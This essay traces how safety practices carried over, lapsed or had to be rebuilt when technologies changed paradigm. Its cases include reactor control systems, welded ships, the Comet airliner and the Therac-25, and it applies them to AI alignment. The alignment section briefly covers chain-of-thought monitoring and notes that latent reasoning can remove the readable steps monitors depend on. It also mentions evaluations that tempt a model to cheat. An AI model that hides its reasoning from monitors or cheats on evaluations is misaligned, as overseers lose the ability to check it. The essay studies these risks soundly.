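# What happened to safety practice when technologies changed paradigm, and what it suggests for AI alignment

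## What changes in a paradigm switch, and what safety practice is made of

In a paradigm switch, a technology is replaced by one that does the same job on a different working principle and fails in different ways. Electronics made this switch when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, aviation when jets replaced piston engines, and industrial control when computers replaced analog circuits. Each time, engineers already knew a great deal about keeping the old technology safe. AI developers have reason to ask what happens to such knowledge when the working principle changes, because much of their safety work concerns one kind of model. The researcher Jon Gauthier argued in 2018 that safety research done within one paradigm of AI may not apply in the next.

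The philosopher Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it for whatever supplies a science with its puzzles and the tools for solving them, and held that a rival paradigm takes over when unsolved anomalies lead to a crisis. A technology can change paradigm without such a crisis. Engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors because transistors were smaller, more durable and more efficient, while the physics that explained vacuum tubes stayed true.

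### Three switches

A vacuum tube is a sealed glass vessel with a hot filament inside. The heat drives electrons off one electrode, the cathode, and a voltage pulls them across the vacuum to another, the anode (James Madison University, *Vacuum tubes*, 2023). In tubes that amplify, a wire grid stands between the two, and a small change in the grid's voltage causes a large change in the current. A transistor does the same job without a filament or a vacuum, inside a solid piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A voltage or current at one pair of its terminals controls the current through another pair.

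A piston engine burns its fuel in separate bursts. A cylinder takes in fuel and air, the piston compresses the mixture, a spark plug ignites it, and the expanding gas drives the piston down. A crankshaft turns that stroke into rotation for the propeller. A jet engine burns its fuel continuously. In the simplest type, described in NASA's *Turbojet Engine*, a compressor raises the pressure of the incoming air and a burner adds about 2 pounds of fuel for every 100 pounds of air. The hot gas then spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and the remaining energy speeds the exhaust out through a nozzle. Both kinds of engine produce thrust by pushing air backwards, but a propeller moves a large mass of air relatively slowly while a jet moves a small mass very fast, according to *Aircraft Engines*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

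A control system measures something, such as the temperature of a reactor's coolant, and acts on the measurement. An analog system represents the temperature as a voltage or current that rises and falls with it, and circuits compare that signal with a limit. A digital system converts the signal into numbers many times a second, and software compares them with the limit. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a study the US nuclear regulator requested, named software as a principal difference between analog and digital systems.

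### Failures and the defences against them

Safety practice consists of the tests, design rules, maintenance routines, training and regulations that a field uses to keep failures rare or harmless. Much of it rests on knowledge of failure mechanisms, the physical or logical processes by which a part or system fails. For example, the readings of analog electronics slowly drift from the true value, so technicians check and readjust the equipment. Digital electronics are essentially free of drift, as the National Research Council noted, although most of the sensors that feed them are still analog. A digital upgrade therefore removes part of the reason for recalibrating the whole chain of sensors and electronics on the old schedule.

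A nuclear reactor's shutdown system can illustrate the main kinds of failure and the main defences. In the typical arrangement, which the National Research Council describes, four parallel channels monitor the plant, and the reactor shuts down if any two signal a problem. Suppose all four measure coolant temperature.

A worn part stops one channel from signalling. A random failure like this affects an individual unit at an unpredictable time. The defence is redundancy, which means having several units do the same job so that the system can tolerate losing one. Three channels remain, and any two of them can still shut the reactor down. Requiring two signals also means that a false alarm from one faulty channel can't shut the reactor down, and it lets technicians test one channel at a time while the plant runs.

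An invented example shows how much redundancy can achieve. Suppose each of four channels fails to respond once in a hundred demands, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three channels fail on the same demand, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million.

If all four channels run the same program, and an error makes it misread temperatures within some narrow range, all four go wrong together when the coolant enters that range. Such an error is a design fault, meaning that it is present in every copy of a system and shows whenever the triggering conditions occur. When several redundant units fail at once for a single reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure (older nuclear documents mostly say "common-mode failure"). A fire in a shared cable room could also cause one. Even if the conditions that trigger the program's error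 arise in only one demand in 10,000, the system fails at least that often, which is about 25 times the rate from independent failures. Adding more identical channels would not help.

Diversity can help. It means making redundant units different so that one fault is unlikely to defeat them all. A loss of coolant flow raises both the pressure and the temperature at the reactor's outlet, so two of the four channels could measure pressure instead of temperature and run different software. If the temperature program failed, those two channels could still shut the reactor down, but only if both were working. Diversity therefore reduces protection against random failures unless the designer adds more channels.

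The plant's engineers can seldom be certain of finding the error by testing. Except in relatively simple designs, digital control systems have too many potential failure mechanisms to test fully, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024). Latent design defects can go unnoticed through ordinary development and verification until an unusual event in the plant triggers them in every redundant part.

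### Four things that can happen to a practice

The move from analog to digital control in reactors supplies an instance of each possible outcome.

A practice counts as carried over if it still works after the switch. One example is using several channels to guard against worn parts. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that digital hardware suffers failures similar to those of analog hardware, so the two-out-of-four arrangement still protects against them.

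Other practices stop working because the facts that justified them have changed, but people still follow them. For example, an engineer may treat four channels as independent because they are separate boxes, even though all four run the same program. The National Research Council saw this danger in upgrades to existing plants. A plant's original licence may have assumed that certain components fail independently, and if digital parts invalidate that assumption, the owner has to redo the safety evaluation. The Council's study also found that the regulator was reviewing digital equipment with standards developed for analog equipment, pending a revision. That is weaker evidence of the same problem, because a rule can be hard to apply and still be sound.

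A third possibility is that a protection disappears without anyone deciding to give it up. This can happen to an unstated protection, which is a safeguard that the old technology provided but no document listed as one. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes an example that fits this definition. Analog plants had many faults that were common to every copy of a part, but the copies differed a little in manufacture, surroundings and use. They therefore tended to fail at different times, and the failures looked random until someone examined them closely. Wyman and Johnson count this scatter among the reasons the industry had stayed out of trouble. Redundant computers that run identical software on nearly identical inputs lose this protection, because they all reach a bug at about the same moment.

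The scatter had never been a complete protection. At the Salem plant, the breakers that should have tripped the reactor all had the same mechanism, and its pivots had not been lubricated as they needed to be, so none would trip on low voltage. In another case, 76 of 185 supposedly independent control rods failed to insert fully. Still, the change with software is real. Wyman and Johnson add that very good quality control can make a common-cause failure more likely, because it makes the copies more alike. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) draws on historical accidents and incidents to show that the risk in software is more than theoretical.

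Finally, a field may have to build a new practice because an old protection has gone or the new technology fails in a way the old one did not. Wyman and Johnson set out the position on digital systems that the US nuclear regulator adopted in the 1990s. Applicants must assume a common-cause failure and work out its consequences for each event in the plant's safety analysis. Where the failure could disable a safety function, they must provide a different means of performing that function that the same fault is unlikely to affect. They must also give operators independent displays and manual controls. The industry had used diversity informally for years, but with software it needed a more methodical way to check whether a plant had enough of it.

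One practice can have two of these outcomes at the same time. In the same equipment, redundancy carried over as a defence against worn parts but stopped working as a defence against shared errors. Whether redundancy survived the switch therefore depends on which failure mechanism it was supposed to guard against.

### Alignment methods and the models they run on

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Four methods are central to it in 2026.

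- Preference training trains a model on judgements of which of its outputs are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second one scores highly.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out what it represents and computes. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to a concept, and may alter such a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
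- Chain-of-thought monitoring uses the fact that many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A person or another model reads those steps for signs of unwanted intentions or behaviour.
- Behavioural evaluation judges a model only by what it does in chosen situations, for instance in a simulated office task that offers a chance to cheat.

Experience with these methods on large language models comes mostly from the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most of these models. (An architecture is the structure of an AI model, which determines how it processes information.) A transformer relates every part of a text to the parts before it, so any earlier word can directly affect the next one. A state-space model reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so it cannot look up anything the summary has lost. A diffusion language model starts from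 blanks or noise and refines many positions at once, over several passes, instead of writing word by word. Latent reasoning is reasoning carried out in a model's internal numbers instead of in words. It is not a separate architecture, and developers can build it into a transformer.

All of these are still neural networks that learn from data, so moving from one to another is arguably a smaller change than moving from a hot filament to silicon. But a change may affect some alignment methods more than others, because they depend on different features of a model. Behavioural evaluation needs only inputs and outputs, so evaluators can run it on anything that produces text. An interpretability tool that traces how a transformer relates one word to another has nothing directly equivalent to trace in a pure state-space model. Chain-of-thought monitoring needs written steps, which latent reasoning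 can remove. Researchers first got models to write out their steps because doing so improved the answers, so for a while readable reasoning was close to an unstated protection. By 2026, safety researchers were well aware of it.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how a paradigm switch affects safety practice varies widely in strength. Accident investigations give the most detail on how a particular practice failed, because investigators can examine the wreckage or read the program line by line. But each investigation starts from a failure and records little about the times the same practice worked, so it can show how the practice failed but rarely how often.

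Component tests compare parts under conditions that the tester controls. They are good at exposing failure mechanisms but poor at exposing problems that depend on how people install, repair or misuse the part. Service records cover real use, often in large numbers, but too much changes at once. An airline that replaced its piston fleet changed its maintenance and pilot training along with its engines, so a fall in accidents does not by itself show which change caused it. Young technologies also have short records. According to *RIL-1101*, a document on hazards in digital nuclear control, digital technology changes too rapidly to build up the kind of operating history that analog and mechanical systems have.

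Experiments come closest to showing cause, because the experimenter can vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. But they usually involve short programs or small models, so applying their results to a reactor or a commercial AI system requires further argument. Comparisons of rulebooks show which practices a field wrote down and which it later removed. They do not show whether anyone obeyed the rules, and they omit protections that nobody wrote down. Theories of technological change offer reasons why some knowledge should survive a switch and some should not, which helps in interpreting the other evidence but cannot replace it.

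The record for AI is much shorter. Experiments that move an alignment method from one architecture to another directly test whether it carries over, but only between existing architectures. Forecasts of the next switch concern systems nobody has built, so for now they rest on argument and whatever support the older cases can provide.

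## Accident investigations: welded ships, the Comet airliner and the Therac-25

Shipyards, airlines and radiotherapy clinics each took up a new technology in the twentieth century and had serious accidents within a few years. Investigators could reconstruct several of these accidents step by step. The change from rivets to welds was smaller than the change from pistons to jets, but it fits the definition of a paradigm change because a weld does the same job as a row of rivets by different means and fails differently.

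### Riveted and welded ships

Until the 1930s most shipyards joined the steel plates of a hull with rivets. The plates overlapped, and workers drove hot rivets through matching holes and hammered the ends flat. Buyers accepted the steel if it met standards for strength and ductility, the capacity to stretch before breaking.

Welding fuses the edges of the plates instead. It is quicker than riveting, and American yards relied on it to build thousands of merchant ships in the Second World War, including the Liberty ships, a standard cargo design. It also makes the hull close to a single piece of steel, rather than an assembly of separate plates like a riveted hull.

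Some of the welded hulls cracked, and the Secretary of the Navy appointed a board to find out why. Its findings appeared in the U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947), and the lecture notes *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)* give its figures. Of 4,694 welded merchant ships, 970 suffered fractures, or about one in five. A crack went all the way across the main load-bearing deck in 24 ships and across the bottom in one, which together make about one ship in 190. Four ships broke in two and crews abandoned four more, so about one in 590 was a total loss. Twenty-six people died. Henry J. Kaiser's yards built many of these ships, and Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* treats the same figures as an impressively safe record. That view is defensible for ships built in a hurry in wartime, but nobody had designed them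 on the assumption that a few would break in two.

The ships broke by brittle fracture. When warm steel breaks, it usually stretches and tears, which absorbs a lot of energy and slows the crack. In a brittle fracture, the metal splits through its crystals with hardly any stretching. This takes so little energy that the load already on the hull can drive a crack across a deck almost instantly. Many steels change from tearing to brittle fracture as they cool. A notch, meaning any sharp irregularity such as a small crack, a square corner or a flawed weld, concentrates stress and so raises the temperature at which this change happens. Steels differ greatly in this notch sensitivity, and pulling a smooth bar apart at room temperature does not reveal it. According to Docs Populi's summary, the 1946 board's first conclusion was that the ships had notches in their structure and notch-sensitive steel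 in their plates.

The tanker *Capitan*, built at a wartime yard in Florida, broke in two in rough seas in December 1948 while under tow to Baltimore. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, examined the pieces for the National Bureau of Standards. Brittle fractures leave herringbone marks that point back to their origin. On the *Capitan*, the marks pointed to a half-round bar, fitted along the top edge of the side plating to protect the hull from scuffing. Earlier bumps had bent the bar and opened small cracks in it where the heat of nearby welds had made the metal brittle. The cracks were old enough to have corroded. Stress was already high at that spot because the raised forward part of the ship ended abruptly there.

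On the day of the accident, the air cooled from 69°F to 34°F in twelve hours while the sea stayed at about 78°F. The exposed top edge of the hull shrank more than the steel below it and went into tension. The waves added more load, and one of the old cracks began to spread. It went from the bar through a small weld into the side plating, and then into the deck.

The Ship Structure Committee, the US body that coordinated research on the problem, sent the findings to the ship's Argentine owners. It told them that the steel had met the standards for strength and ductility, design and workmanship had been normal, and the crew could not have foreseen or prevented the break. When the Maritime Commission bought the steel, engineers had not yet recognised notch sensitivity as an important part of steel quality. The Committee also saw no reason to amend the 1946 board's conclusions. By then the bureau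 was also examining plates from other broken ships. *Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) was a first report on that work.

For new ships, the US authorities revised the steel specifications, the design details and the standards of workmanship. Existing ships were already built of the old steel, so their owners fitted barriers to stop cracks, usually riveted girders or slots cut in the plating and covered with riveted straps. A crack that reached a slot would stop because the metal ended there. The Committee conceded that this was only a defensive measure, but it had found nothing better for ships already afloat.

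A common explanation of the fractures is that riveted seams had been stopping cracks for decades. A crack that reaches the edge of a riveted plate has to start again in the next one, whereas a weld gives it a continuous path. If that is right, riveting had also kept cracks from spreading, though its official purpose was only to hold the plates together.

The *Capitan* supports the mechanism, because its crack crossed from one part of the hull to the next where welds joined them. The straps support it too, since engineers are unlikely to have chosen riveted barriers without some confidence that cracks stop at them. But neither fact shows how much riveted seams had limited cracking. Measuring that would require comparing riveted and welded ships with the same steel and design details in equally cold water. British trials in the 1940s did compare a welded ship with a riveted sister, but they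 mainly produced data on the stresses in ships' hulls. The board's own conclusion concerned notches and steel, which explain why cracks started. Rivets could not have prevented cracks from starting, and a rivet hole is itself a kind of notch.

The most likely explanation is that shipyards had been using notch-sensitive steel for years and that riveted seams had kept many fractures small, though the evidence about the seams is indirect. If this explanation is correct, the strength and ductility standards for steel are another example of a practice kept after it stopped working, because they had been good enough only while the seams stopped cracks from spreading.

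### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner. Makers then showed that a fuselage was safe mainly by showing that it was strong. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules required a cabin to be designed for twice the working pressure P, the difference between inside and outside pressure in normal flight. They also required a proof test, in which the maker pumped the cabin up to 1.33P to confirm that nothing gave way. The fatigue requirements were the same for pressurised and unpressurised aircraft.

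Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that Wilhelm Albert had published on fatigue in 1837 and that it had caused railway failures in the 1840s. But designers still lacked a good way to predict it, or test for it, in a complicated structure.

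The jet engine made this gap important. Jets are most economical at high altitude, where the outside air is too thin to breathe, so the Comet flew at 35,000 feet and above with a strongly pressurised cabin. Its working pressure was about 8.25 pounds per square inch, or more than half a ton on every square foot of skin. Each flight applied and removed that load once.

On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry attributed the crash to severe gusts or the pilot's handling, and that remains the official cause. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland modified the aircraft to guard against every cause anyone had thought of, including engine fire, broken turbine blades and wing fatigue, but not fuselage fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen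 days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Investigators then submerged the whole fuselage of the Comet G-ALYU in a tank, filled its cabin with water, and repeatedly pumped in more to imitate successive flights. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the structure apart as it would if the cabin were filled with air. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights, about 3,060 in all, the fuselage failed at the corner of an escape hatch. The result helped investigators decide where to search the seabed off Elba, and the search recovered the part of the crashed aircraft where the break had begun. The break had started at a window for a radio aerial in the top of the fuselage, and the metal there had clear marks of fatigue. (Aerossurance notes that popular accounts usually blame a square passenger window.) Divers and salvage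 crews could recover very little from the deep water off Naples, so the same explanation for that crash rests on its similarity to the one off Elba.

The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. De Havilland's test fuselage had lasted 16,000 cycles, and the company had designed the Comet for 10,000.

However, De Havilland had already pressurised that prototype fuselage to between 1P and 2P about 30 times, and then to slightly over P another 2,000 times. The company had gone well beyond the rules, designing for 2.5P and proof-testing to 2P instead of 1.33P. In the summer of 1953, when the Comet was already in service, British regulators proposed a fatigue test for pressurised fuselages. De Havilland then cycled the same fuselage between zero and P until it failed.

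The earlier overloads had changed the metal at the window corners. Stress is much higher at a sharp corner than elsewhere, but de Havilland had calculated only an average for the surrounding area, which was less than half the strength of the alloy. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) later used strain gauges on another Comet to estimate a stress of up to 47,700 pounds per square inch at the edge of one window at normal working pressure. The specification for the skin alloy guaranteed that it would withstand about 58,000 before breaking, but only about 45,000 before it began to stretch permanently by a measurable amount. An ordinary flight therefore stressed the worst corner to about the point where permanent stretching began, and a test at twice the pressure must have taken it far beyond that point.

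Metal that has stretched permanently in this way is harder. It also no longer fits its surroundings, so when the pressure drops, the metal around it springs back and squeezes it, and later cycles pull on it less. Both effects delay fatigue cracks. The proof test had in effect made the prototype's weakest points more resistant to fatigue, and no production Comet had received that treatment.

The loading in de Havilland's test was probably a further source of error. Atkinson and his colleagues tested their fuselage with pressure alone, and the first crack appeared after 5,248 cycles. G-ALYU, whose test had included loads on the wings, had failed after about half as many cycles as their fuselage took to reach its first failure, and its cracks had grown about four times as fast. They concluded that the usual simplifications in fatigue tests tend to overstate an aircraft's life in service. De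 Havilland's 16,000 cycles were also pressure cycles, so the hardened corners may not account for the whole gap.

The same work is relevant to the ships because it shows that a row of rivets can both start a crack and delay one. All the cracks began at rivet holes near the corners of windows and hatches. Yet where rivets fastened the skin to the frames, cracks slowed down, and one that entered a rivet hole stayed there for more than 1,800 cycles. Thin aluminium under repeated pressure is very different from cold steel plate, but the finding fits the view that riveted ships had partial protection against large fractures and none against small ones.

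A British rule already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely remote, and the FAA observes that the Comet did not comply. The rule was sound, but nobody had a valid way to test whether a pressurised jet met it. Regulators added a test in 1956, when the revised rule called for repeated loading of a complete pressure cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

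Strength testing was still necessary, because a cabin has to withstand its pressure. The mistake was to treat a large margin of strength as evidence of a long life. De Havilland's caution made this mistake worse, because the higher proof pressure hardened the specimen more than the compulsory test would have.

Designers also changed their approach to structures. The Comet was a safe-life design, meaning the maker estimates how many flights a critical part can safely make and replaces or repairs it before then. If the estimate is ten times too high, nothing else prevents an accident. Boeing and other manufacturers built their jets to be fail-safe instead. A fail-safe structure can survive the failure of one part because it has redundant paths for the load and features that stop or turn a crack. These crack-stopping features do the same job as the riveted straps on the ships.

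Fail-safe design depends on somebody finding the damage before the remaining parts fail too, which can be hard. On Atkinson and colleagues' specimen, a crack had used up about 90 per cent of its life by the time it was a quarter of an inch long, and they could find cracks that small only because they had stripped the paint and knew where to look. A Boeing 707 lost half its tailplane to fatigue in 1977. Today's standard, damage tolerance, combines the two approaches. The maker has to show that the structure stays safe with specified damage for as long as the interval between inspections.

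### The Therac-25

A medical linear accelerator treats tumours with electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumours it uses the electrons directly, and magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. For deeper ones it fires the electrons into a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much that the X-ray mode needs about 100 times the electron current. A rotating turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The worst failure is firing the electron current meant for X-ray mode without the target and filter in place.

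Makers traditionally prevented this with interlocks, which are switches and circuits that physically stop the beam unless the equipment is in place. The designers of the Therac-20, a joint product of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR, added a computer to an older machine that could work without one, and they kept the interlocks. AECL then designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the company decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware protection, since software could do the checking.

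AECL analysed the risks in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained from the analysis. They noted that software does not wear out, and they attributed computer errors to faulty components and to random disturbances from radiation and electrical noise. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the selection of the wrong mode, without justifying either number. They were right about wear, but their method was suited to random failures, while the machine's safety now depended mostly on the absence of design faults.

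Eleven clinics installed the Therac-25. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
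| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads in AECL's reconstruction | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
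| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died in April of complications from the overdose |

AECL repeatedly told clinics that an overdose was impossible. After the Hamilton accident, its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. They changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When the first Yakima patient developed striped burns three months later, the staff did not believe the machine could be responsible, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as a reason.

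The hospital physicist at Tyler, Fritz Hager, found the first software fault. Hager sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they repeated it until the same error message appeared. It appeared only when they typed fast. Leveson and Turner explain the program's behaviour from AECL's own description, which leaves some gaps. In outline, it went like this:

1. The operator types "x" for X-rays by mistake, completes the form and arrives at the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program records that data entry is complete.
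2. The program looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts to set the machine's bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. During those seconds it runs a delay routine several times. The routine looks for changes to the form only while a certain marker is on, and it switches the marker off at the end of its first run. After that, the program misses any change.
4. The operator notices the "x", moves the cursor up, replaces it with "e" for electrons and returns to the command line before the 8 seconds are over. The screen now shows the correct treatment.
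5. Another part of the program, running at the same time, reads the corrected entry and turns the turntable to the electron position.
6. The magnets are ready. The program checks that the cursor has visited the command line, finds that it has, and goes ahead with beam settings for X-rays and a turntable set for electrons. No routine compares the two.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of several simultaneous activities finishes first. Beginners type too slowly to cause it, and ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. The operator at Tyler had become quick through practice. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so in the first accident she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient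 received a second burst.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on a teaching machine tripped up to three times a week whenever new students arrived, then not at all for months. Leveson and Turner report that, after hearing about the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits, of the kind confused students make, triggered the same error. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

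Those circuits were only partly an unstated protection. Everyone knew they were safety devices, but apparently nobody had noted that they were protecting patients from the software. Because the circuits worked, the software acquired a clean record. AECL's programmers reused routines from the Therac-20, and the company's quality assurance manager did not know it. Nobody was in a position to recognize that a blown fuse in Chicago was a warning about a machine in Texas.

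The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. Instead of setting that variable to a fixed number, the code added one to it on every pass through a routine. The variable could count only to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient. AECL's correction was simple. No one has established which faults caused the first three accidents.

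By February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. A director there wrote that the agency could not find every way the program might fail, and doubted that the known errors were the only ones. Leveson and Turner recount that AECL's earlier plan had concentrated on the errors found so far, and that the agency now also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. The final plan of July 1987 added a circuit, independent of the computer, that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The Therac-20 had always had this kind of protection. The circuit works whether the cause is a race condition, a faulty counter or something nobody has thought of.

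Thirty years later, Leveson's review of what engineers had learned, *The Therac-25* (2017), found that they still often replace hardware interlocks with software and assume that a program that was safe in one system will be safe in another. Her explanation applies to many switches to a new technology. Engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before use. The remaining failures came from wear, so a reliable machine was, near enough, a safe one. Software can be reliable and still unsafe. The Therac-25's program was reliable by any ordinary standard, and according to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), it ran successfully tens of thousands of times before the first overdose.

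Some features of the Therac-25 case limit how far it generalises. One person wrote the program, with little documentation, and AECL was slow to follow up complaints. Leveson also maintains that almost all software accidents come from faulty requirements, where the program does what its specification says but the specification is wrong. The Therac-25 was unusual in that its accidents involved coding errors. A better programmer might have avoided them, though the programmer's skill would have mattered less with an interlock in place.

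### Finding a mechanism and counting failures

These explanations are strongest where somebody reproduced the failure. Investigators reproduced the Comet's in a water tank, and Hager reproduced the Therac-25's at the keyboard. Without such a test, investigators can settle on the wrong cause. AECL probably did so at Hamilton, where it suspected a switch. The investigators of the Calcutta crash may have done so too, since a British minister wondered in 1954 whether that crash and the one off Elba had a common cause. The Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and could find out nothing about the programmer's training.

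Of the three inquiries, only the ship board's counted a whole fleet, and that count covers only welded ships. The Therac-25's six overdoses among eleven machines are a terrible record for one product, but they don't give an accident rate for machines that use software instead of hardware interlocks. Leveson's objection to numerical risk assessment also rests only on accidents. She writes that in every software accident she had studied, an assessment had persuaded managers that the accident could not happen. Those assessments were badly wrong, but her evidence doesn't show how many others were right.

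Jet engines, which took the Comet to 35,000 feet, proved more reliable than the piston engines before them, but a reader who knew jets only from the Comet inquiry would not learn that.

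## Component tests and failure-rate handbooks: vacuum tubes to transistors

Vacuum tubes failed so often that engineers could study large numbers of failures. Between September 1951 and March 1953, a research programme at eight US military bases collected 45,013 tubes that technicians had removed from equipment. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956) describes this programme and several like it. Reliability engineering, the practice of estimating how often equipment will fail and looking for ways to make it fail less, grew out of this work. By the time transistors replaced tubes, reliability engineers had their own tests, habits and formulas.

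### The trouble with tubes

During the Second World War, up to 60 per cent of the airborne equipment that the US shipped to the Far East arrived damaged. As much as half of the equipment and spares in storage became unserviceable before anyone used it. In 1949 about 70 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working properly, and the Navy kept nine tubes in the supply line for every one in operation.

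Henney and colleagues also report that technicians replaced five times as many tubes as other components. That ratio seems to come from comparing 180,000 tubes replaced in 4,000 pieces of equipment with 37,000 other parts replaced in only 1,850 pieces. Per piece of equipment, technicians replaced 45 tubes and 20 other parts, a ratio of a little over two to one, so tubes were still the least reliable part, but by a smaller margin.

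The military first blamed tube failures on shock and vibration, so it bought sturdier tubes. C. Raymond Knight, a General Electric engineer who began working with the airlines on better tubes in 1948, recalls that this missed the main causes (*Oral-History:C. Raymond Knight*, 1999). A typical tube's heater needed 6.3 volts, give or take 10 per cent, but equipment designers had wired the heaters in strings across a supply that ranged from 20 to 28 volts, about 17 per cent either side of the middle. Metal shields around the tubes also trapped heat. Knight's team asked the airlines to log each tube's operating hours and return the tubes that failed. For the military, the team later fitted whole sets of new tubes and labelled each one, so it also knew the age of the surviving tubes.

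By August 1954, Cornell University had tested about 100,000 tubes that technicians had rejected, and roughly 30 per cent of them met their specifications. The replacement figures therefore reflect technicians' decisions as well as tube failures.

In August 1952 the Department of Defense set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE). In its 1957 report, *Reliability of Military Electronic Equipment*, AGREE called on the services to state the reliability they needed as a number and to test equipment against it before accepting it. Once contracts included such a number, designers needed a way to estimate the reliability of equipment before it was built, and failure-rate handbooks gave them one.

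### Life tests, burn-in and derating

A life test runs a batch of parts and records when they fail. Transistors made such tests harder because they failed so rarely. The TX-0, an experimental computer at MIT, began running in April 1956 with about 3,600 transistors. According to *TX-0 Computer History* (McKenzie, 1974), engineers removed and retested about 800 of them after 6,000 hours and found nothing worse than a slight loss of current gain. By 1974 the machine had run for nearly 49,000 hours with fewer than a dozen transistor failures, or less than 0.1 per million transistor-hours. These figures exclude a memory unit added in 1958, which had about 20 failures, mostly in transistors that carried high currents.

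To get failures within weeks, testers raise the temperature, because heat speeds up many of the processes that destroy a part. They usually calculate the gain from the Arrhenius equation:

A = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here A is the acceleration factor, E is the activation energy of the failure mechanism, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are absolute. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025), on electronics for a neutrino detector, shows how engineers multiply the number of devices by the hours of testing and by A to get equivalent device-hours, then divide the number of failures by that total. If 100 parts run hot for 1,000 hours and A is 80, the test counts as 8 million device-hours. If nothing fails, the tester can be 90 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per million hours.

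The calculation is only valid if heat speeds up the mechanism that would cause failures in service. *Reliability Testing and Prediction Techniques for High Power Silicon Transistors* (Fewer and Tomlinson, 1967) reports work that Texas Instruments did for the US Air Force. In one transistor that failed in storage at 350°C, gold had migrated through the silicon. A transistor in ordinary use might never get hot enough for that to matter. Life testing carried over from tubes to transistors, but accelerated tests require knowledge of failure mechanisms that tests under normal conditions do not.

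Burn-in means running new parts for a while before putting them into equipment, so that the defective ones fail first. Tubes were most likely to fail in their first 50 or 100 hours. Burn-in carried over to semiconductors too, since those with manufacturing defects also tend to fail early, but the early period can be much longer. Peter, Das and Pecht, in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, cite semiconductor tests from 1971 in which the failure rate kept falling for many thousands of hours. A burn-in as short as that for tubes would have caught only some of those failures. Testers also looked for other warning signs. Fewer and Tomlinson found that the most informative measurement on a power transistor was its thermal impedance, or how much it heats up for a given power. The Air Force put their screening procedure into its specification for one series of transistors.

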